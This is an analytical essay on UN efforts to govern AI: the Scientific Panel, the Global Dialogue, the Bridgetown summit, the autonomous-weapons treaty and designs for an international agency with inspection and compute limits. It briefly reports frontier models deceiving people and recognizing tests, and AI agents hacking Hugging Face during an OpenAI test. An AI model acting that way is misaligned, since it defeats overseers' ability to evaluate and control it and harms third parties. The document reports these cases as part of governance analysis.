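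The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and it mostly kept to that rule. It came closest to breaking it when it described a UN platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The platform may be promising, but UN officials who supported the panel also have an interest in it.

Tucker and colleagues also criticize the report's substance. They argue that it understates disagreement, although documenting it is part of the panel's task, and that it relies heavily on evidence from AI developers despite warning about companies that assess themselves. They also ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get so much more space than the everyday harms of existing systems. The panel calls the document preliminary and has promised wider consultation, so its next annual report will be a fairer test.

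### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's yearly AI for Good summit. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired it. They reported more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

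Other counts differ widely. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. At an event recorded by the Global Network Initiative, Tammsaar mentioned over 100 countries and 2,200 participants. Even by the lowest count, the meeting was large by UN standards.

Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion of AI. This is hard to accept literally, because ITU and 53 UN entities had held an AI Governance Dialogue in the same city a year earlier. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reported participants from around 170 countries. Guterres may have meant negotiations among governments outside the UN, and the advisory body had found that 118 countries were missing from those.

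The Dialogue does not negotiate, so it could not adopt rules. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in his opening speech. Under the pledge, companies would test any system that children can use, with independent oversight, and would stop their systems from producing sexual images of children. He also wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. Bengio told delegates that, in tests, frontier models had deceived people and recognized when they were being tested.

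The formal product was the chairs' summary, which records broad support for narrowing the AI gap between rich and poor countries, building skills and infrastructure, and protecting human rights and children. Tammsaar considered the creation of a UN platform the main achievement, a modest but reasonable claim for a first meeting. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), of an Indian research group, called the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are closing.

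The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger task. Its chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will go into a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Camelli and de Mooij want governments to use the two meetings to prepare a "roadmap" with annexes they could negotiate, including a common framework for testing frontier models. The resolution neither prevents nor requires a later negotiation.

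### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Gill said 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organizers expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They planned no negotiated outcome.

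Guterres called on member states to coordinate efforts and, within the next year, to develop "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He wanted it "backed by independent and credible oversight".

He asked for less when he spoke to reporters at the close, calling on governments to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that could not carry these out alone. Gill had already explained that countries would use the framework to build their own AI safety systems, and that it was neither a treaty nor regulation.

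The demand was small, and governments could meet it without ratifying anything. The hard part is "independent and credible oversight", because neither Guterres nor Gill explained who would provide it or how an inspector would get access to a company's models.

Small states supported him most openly. Mottley said that a government should be able to cut off a foreign AI system in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of buying it. She also agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

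Many other governments also wanted action on AI safety, but the texts they had signed came from other governments. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted companies to accept its principles before they could sell in participating markets. That condition would penalize companies that stayed out, while Guterres's framework has no such penalty. These texts also show that states do not depend on the Secretary-General for ideas.

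AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. In September, President Trump hosted American technology executives who accepted a voluntary code of conduct on safety. That month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on. Neither the United States nor China has endorsed the Bridgetown framework, and the deadline falls in the term of the next secretary-general, whom the Security Council has yet to choose.

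### The treaty he asked for on autonomous weapons

Guterres set a firmer deadline for a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. His July 2023 policy paper, *A New Agenda for Peace*, urged governments to conclude a binding one by 2026. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate the rest. He repeated the appeal that October with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

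Governments had been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. A formal expert group first met in 2017 under Gill, who was then India's disarmament ambassador. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. In 2019 it agreed on eleven nonbinding principles. In 2023 the convention's members told it to draft elements of an "instrument" for a conference in 2026, without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

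Russia has been the most consistent opponent of a treaty. India, Israel and the United States have also resisted binding rules, and American officials have preferred voluntary standards. China has backed a ban in principle but defines the weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover few real systems.

The General Assembly adopted resolutions expressing concern about lethal autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and 166 to 3 a year later. The United States voted for both, but joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution in late 2025. None of these resolutions opened treaty negotiations.

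More than 120 governments support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but none was in place when Guterres spoke in Bridgetown, five weeks before his deadline for one. He told the summit that letting a machine choose whom to kill was "absolutely unacceptable" and that two countries held most of the capacity to weaponize AI. Governments gave him the Scientific Panel he asked for because they could ignore it, but denied him the treaty because it would have restricted their armies.

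Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the consensus forum. Canada did this with landmines in 1996 and had a treaty within about a year, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same gap, which would be more serious if the states outside it were the ones building the most advanced systems.

The Scientific Panel can't help on military AI because of a clause that negotiators added in June 2025. Its first report even left out the risks of chemical and biological misuse of AI where they touch on military matters.

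### UNESCO and the telecommunication union

Other UN leaders besides Guterres have also worked on AI. In November 2021, during Audrey Azoulay's term as head of UNESCO, its 193 member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the first text on the subject that nearly all governments had accepted. It calls for human oversight, transparency and the protection of privacy, and opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. UNESCO has also developed a questionnaire that governments can use to find gaps in their laws and skills, and the advisory body recommended it.

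The United States was outside UNESCO at the time. UNESCO moved faster than Guterres because its conference could adopt a recommendation without first creating a new body. As a result, however, no independent experts check what governments do with the recommendation.

ITU, which sets technical standards for telecommunications, has run AI for Good since 2017. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), it offered the chairs' summary of its 2025 meeting as material for the new UN Dialogue. Its deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, spoke of a "huge hunger" for inclusive governance of AI. The UN bodies have benefited from ITU's attendees and venue, but they also compete with it. A minister who could make only one AI trip a year could have attended ITU's dialogue one year and the UN's the next, and heard much the same discussion.

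### The panel and the Dialogue on the five questions

| Question | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis apart from the head | Yes | Yes |
| Own money | No | No |
| Outlasts the head | Too early | Too early |
| Powerful states take part | Partly | Partly |
| Would be missed | Not yet | No |

The Assembly's resolution protects both bodies when Guterres leaves, but the Assembly can reconsider their terms when it reviews the Compact. The bodies have partial support from powerful states at best. China supports both and has experts on the panel. The panel's American experts serve as individuals, and their government opposes the panel.

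Some governments would miss the panel more than others. The United States, China and Britain have their own experts, and Bengio already leads the separate safety report that began at the British summit. A finance or health ministry in a small country has no such experts, so a free, readable assessment could be useful to it. Five months after the panel's first report, it is hard to point to a rule that any government or company has changed because of it.

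The Dialogue would be easier to replace, since ITU's meeting could take over most of its work. The Dialogue could do better on the last question if the 2027 consultations lead to a text that governments apply at home. Countries outside the smaller clubs would then have helped write that text.

Both bodies could fail even if no one opposed them. The panel depends on a handful of donors, and all 40 members' terms end on the same day in February 2029. Unless governments change the procedure, the next Secretary-General will have to find replacements and send the General Assembly a new list.

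## Who could create a stronger body for advanced AI

Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can test an AI system or tell a company what to do. On 24 November 2026, the day after the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked the Security Council for stronger measures. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and common ways to evaluate and verify the risks. He said AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants.

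People who want a stronger body usually give it some of these six functions:

- Shared scientific assessment: experts tell all governments what the evidence shows.
- Common evaluation methods: testers agree on procedures, so that a result from one country means the same in another.
- Incident reporting: developers or governments tell others when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does.
- Safety standards: a text sets out what a developer must do before training or releasing a powerful model.
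- Inspection: outsiders check what frontier developers are doing.
- Limits on computing power: governments cap the chips or calculations that anyone may use to train a model.

The Scientific Panel already provides assessments. No body with worldwide membership yet performs the other five functions for frontier AI.

### The designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorted the possible functions into four models. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel.

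| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on benefits and risks | The climate panel, the ozone treaty's scientific panel | Little research to assess, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps check compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Persuading states to join, keeping up with AI |
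| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or build advanced AI and share access to it | The Global Fund, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers and computing power for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

To check compliance, the governance organization could have countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. It could check whether each country has adequate rules and enforces them, as the aviation agency does. Or it could send inspectors to large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected countries to find it harder to agree on more intrusive checks.

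Later in 2023 Robert Trager, another co-author, and different colleagues proposed a version in which an international organization would certify countries, and participating governments would refuse AI products from countries without a certificate. National regulators would still police their own companies, so foreign inspectors would not have to enter American or Chinese laboratories.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an equivalent of the IAEA, with the power to inspect and audit them. Guterres said in June that he favoured the idea, but that only member states could create such an agency. In 2024, his advisory body decided not to recommend one yet.

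The idea came up again in 2026. In September Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated for Secretary-General, said that governments should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons and that the United States and China had to agree on it, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). In October Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. The IAEA's own head, Rafael Grossi, had told RIA Novosti in July that he was no great supporter of "AI governance", and asked how anyone could put Russia, China and the United States in one bag and pretend to manage it.

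Some proposals would go further than inspection. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and track AI chips.

UN writers have concentrated on coordination. In *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a UN University paper for the advisory body, Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023) argued that countries acting alone cannot regulate a technology that crosses borders. They expected that without the UN, national and regional efforts would overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. They wanted to build the architecture from existing models of global governance, and asked the advisory body to decide how wide the architecture's scope should be and how quickly its rules should adapt.

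The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), the work of more than 40 UN bodies, found no single institutional model that would suit all of AI. It recommended continuing with a network of agencies and warned that lessons from aviation, shipping and nuclear energy should be applied with care because AI is decentralized. That warning is sensible and matches Grossi's objection. But the writers worked for agencies that a new body might displace, a risk that also led the six agencies with AIDS programmes to oppose a merger.

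The newest proposals are less detailed. In September 2026, more than 100 AI experts called for independent oversight of the top companies, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026). Xinhua reported that participants at Bridgetown backed an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries.

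### How governments founded the nuclear agency

The IAEA is the most cited precedent, and a president started it. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspection while the Americans kept their bombs, and a UN commission argued about the plan for years without result. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower made a smaller proposal to the General Assembly. Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful uses.

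American diplomats negotiated privately with the Soviet Union in 1954, but Moscow wanted governments to ban nuclear weapons first. The United States went ahead with seven other countries, including Britain, Canada and uranium suppliers such as Belgium and South Africa. The eight wrote a draft statute, then brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil in early 1956. A conference of 81 states at UN headquarters approved the text on 23 October 1956. It took effect in July 1957, after ratification by the required 18 states, which had to include at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States.

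Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, played a supporting role. At the Assembly's request, he organized a conference in Geneva in August 1955 where Soviet and Western scientists shared nuclear research that their governments had kept secret. The conference showed that the two sides could cooperate. But governments wrote the statute, and the agency's first head was Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman from New York.

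The founding of the IAEA is a poor precedent for a Secretary-General who wants to create an agency. It is a better one for a US president, though even Eisenhower did not get what he had described. Governments contributed little nuclear material to the pool he proposed, and broad inspections began only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty came about because both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

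Countries also accepted the agency's inspections in return for nuclear technology. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar bargain, in which countries that accept AI standards would get access to advanced models or computing power. This offer would be worth less than the agency's, because few countries in the 1950s could get a reactor without help from a nuclear power, whereas anyone today can buy access to many leading AI models, and some developers publish theirs for free.

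### What each function would need

An executive head can start whatever needs only staff, willing experts and a donor. A General Assembly majority can add a legal basis that outlasts the head's tenure, but on AI it can only make recommendations. The head needs a government to introduce the resolution, but this is easy because any member state can do so at any time, as former negotiator Tony Oweke points out in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

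| Function | What a head could start alone | What an Assembly majority could add | What needs the United States and China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment | A group of advisers | A lasting panel, which now exists | Evidence about unreleased models |
| Evaluation methods | Meetings of testers and a draft method | A mandate to maintain the method | Tests before release |
| Incident reporting | A register of public and volunteered reports | An office to receive reports, and a common form | Reports from inside the laboratories |
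| Safety standards | A draft | A non-binding standard | Legal duties on most frontier developers |
| Inspection | Visits that a company agrees to | A body with no right of entry | Entry to laboratories and data centres |
| Limits on computing power | A study or an appeal | A recommendation | The limit itself and any checks on it |

Assessment is the easiest function because it needs no change in anyone's behaviour. The Scientific Panel can also work quickly. On 21 September 2026 it published its first thematic brief, on AI agents, after agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test between May and July, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). But the panel has no right to companies' records, so it depends on what companies and outside investigators choose to disclose.

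A secretariat could also write a common evaluation method, since any regulator can adopt one. The International Telecommunication Union already negotiates technical standards with companies. Testing unreleased models would be harder because companies would have to agree to give access. Companies agreed to give American and British government institutes early access to some models in 2024, but they had reason to want good relations with governments that could regulate them, and the UN has nothing comparable to offer.

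Incident reporting is where heads of international organizations have the most unused room to act. A register of public reports needs nobody's consent, and the OECD has run one based on news articles since 2023. Friederike Schüür, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, told Stokel-Walker that international action may be achievable on detecting and sharing information about incidents. She thinks the UN should leave to national governments whatever they can handle themselves.

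The IAEA's staff showed how to prepare for this. In January 1985 the agency published expert guidelines on what a country should tell others when a release of radioactive material crosses a border. Governments did little with them until April 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl and the Soviet Union took two days to announce it. Negotiators then used the guidelines as the basis for a treaty on early notification, which governments adopted that September and the Soviet Union signed.

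A Secretary-General could have a similar text on AI incidents ready before the next serious one. The result might be narrow, however. The treaty adopted after Chernobyl lets states decide for themselves whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and governments would probably want the same freedom for military AI.

Other governments could do part of the work on safety standards without the United States or China. The Montreal Protocol stopped its members from importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. Ho and colleagues describe a similar rule in aviation, where states refuse flights from places that lack international certification. If the European Union and other large markets made a UN standard a condition of sale, American companies would have to meet it there. The standard would not cover models that a company uses only internally or sells only at home. Those governments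 could also write the standard themselves, so they would need the UN mainly to gain support from countries outside their group.

The General Assembly could create an inspectorate for AI laboratories, but its inspectors would need permission from the country where each laboratory is located. The Security Council can impose inspections, as it did on Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China can each veto them. Both have reason to do so, since foreign inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Ho and colleagues think that automated monitoring of large training runs might reduce that risk, but they expect negotiations over verification to be difficult. Governments agreed on verification for chemical weapons but not for biological weapons.

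Limits on computing power depend on the few countries that design, make and use advanced chips. Guterres said in September that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not work, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His objection supports limits that governments agree on and check, but the UN cannot check them without inspection.

A cap on the largest training runs would also stop fewer dangerous models each year. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, as chips get cheaper and methods improve. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later, and many more countries would have to take part in the cap.

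### Do UN staff know what governments do not?

Johnson and Urpelainen's explanation of why governments delegate to officials starts from governments' lack of knowledge. The UN has little knowledge about frontier AI that the leading governments need. The 2024 white paper recommended that the UN system develop its own detailed AI expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute employs more than a hundred technical staff, while the Scientific Panel depends on a small, partly borrowed staff. The companies know far more about their own models than any government does.

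Officials' help is worth much less when the government has its own expertise, as the worked example from their model shows. In that example, officials whose ideal design was at 1 cut the government's loss from 9 to 0.89, so their help was worth 8.11. Suppose that a national institute knows enough to reduce the possible error from 6 to 2. If the government builds alone, its loss is now 2²/3, or 1.33, and the same officials can lower that only to 0.67. Their help is then worth 0.67, and the government may decide to do without them.

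UN staff have more to offer the many governments without an AI institute. They know which ministries in which countries lack testers, and they can run a programme in a hundred places at once, as WHO did on AIDS. That makes them useful for training, incident reporting and explaining evidence, but it does not help them design an inspection of a frontier laboratory. Oweke sees the gap in expertise between companies and public bodies as a reason for the companies to engage with the UN, but says they have mostly failed to do so in any meaningful way.

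The telecommunication union launched its AI for Good Global Commission around the July meetings in Geneva, with more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A UN body could get expertise this way, but it would then rely on the companies it was supposed to check. Critics already object to such ties on the Scientific Panel.

### Could an opponent block it?

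Johnson and Urpelainen's model also assumes that a leading government wants a new body and that opponents cannot stop it. The United States cannot stop the Assembly from creating an AI agency, as the 117 to 2 vote on the Scientific Panel showed, but it can leave the agency with little to do by staying out. When France stayed out of the International Energy Agency, the other members still had oil stocks to share. A frontier AI agency without the United States and China would lack jurisdiction over almost all the leading developers, much as a sovereign bankruptcy treaty without New York would lack jurisdiction over much of the debt.

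China's position is less clear. It voted for the panel and supports the Dialogue, but neither body inspects anyone, so this support does not show whether China would allow inspections of its laboratories. No government with a leading AI industry has asked the UN to design a stronger body. Most of the delegation Johnson studied began with such a request.

A coalition of other countries could lead instead. For example, the states behind the Norwegian and Finnish call on frontier models could create an agency for evaluation and incident reports and hope that the big producers would join later. According to Ho and colleagues, smaller groups decide faster but may find it harder to enlist other countries afterwards.

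### The case for optimism

Governments have changed their minds quickly after a shock, as they did about nuclear inspection after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. There have been several shocks in 2026, including the Hugging Face attack. Bengio said of the attack that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

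Some of the companies now want rules too. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other company heads called for slower development. Amodei wants independent oversight to catch up first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backs the idea, according to Stokel-Walker, but Amodei's supporters have not helped to work out the details. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so it has a reason to want a rule that binds them all. American chemical firms were in a comparable position on CFCs in 1987, and their government pushed for a treaty.

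The United States and China are also discussing AI. Their governments held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing in December.

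An incident channel between the United States and China is close to one of the six functions. If it worked, they might let other governments use a version of it, which the UN would be an obvious place to run. The two countries have cooperated on AI at the UN before. In 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, China sponsored another, and each supported the other's.

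### The case for doubt

The same talks could make a UN body less likely. Two governments that can settle a matter between themselves have little reason to hand it to an organization where 191 others also vote. During the Cold War, the superpowers set up their hotline and negotiated their main limits on nuclear missiles directly. Trump gave no details of the guardrails he had discussed with Xi, so it is not yet clear whether they are substantive.

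The United States explicitly opposes a UN role. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A year later, Guterres warned about the risk from AI shortly after Trump had played it down, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

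Oweke expects the year's events to change little at the UN in the short run. He says a larger UN role depends on convincing the US government and its allies, "an extremely uphill task". Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. She sees the UN's job as protecting everyone else's interests.

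The doubts are strongest about inspection and limits on computing power, because no mechanism in the record can overcome a host country's refusal. They are weaker about incident reporting and evaluation, which could begin without the United States and be useful to other countries from the start. A new shock might change American policy, but the United States would probably negotiate first with China and with its own allies, as it did with other oil-importing countries after the 1973 embargo, and any UN role would come later.

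### Rival routes

Governments with AI institutes already have their own network. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Their testers have run joint exercises to see whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. Such consistency is most of what a common evaluation method requires. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

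The network has technical staff and some access to companies' models, which the UN lacks. It has no treaty and no power to inspect. China is not a member, and Kenya is the only African member. A UN head could offer to share the network's methods with countries outside it. This would cost little and would not compete with the institutes, though China might distrust tests it had no part in designing.

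At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in the city. Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea that autumn. Chinese officials said it would help share technology and skills with developing countries, align countries' AI rules, and support the UN's work.

Such a body could attract many countries because it offers the access to AI they asked for in Geneva and Bridgetown. It would be closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative in Ho and colleagues' scheme than to an inspectorate. The United States is unlikely to join an organization headquartered in Shanghai, and China is unlikely to accept tests written by a network that excludes it.

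The UN is still the one place where the United States and China both already sit, which gives the next Secretary-General an opening that neither government has. The Secretary-General could use it only if both governments changed their positions. Washington would have to stop treating a UN role in AI as a threat, and Beijing would have to accept checks on its own laboratories as well as help for other countries.
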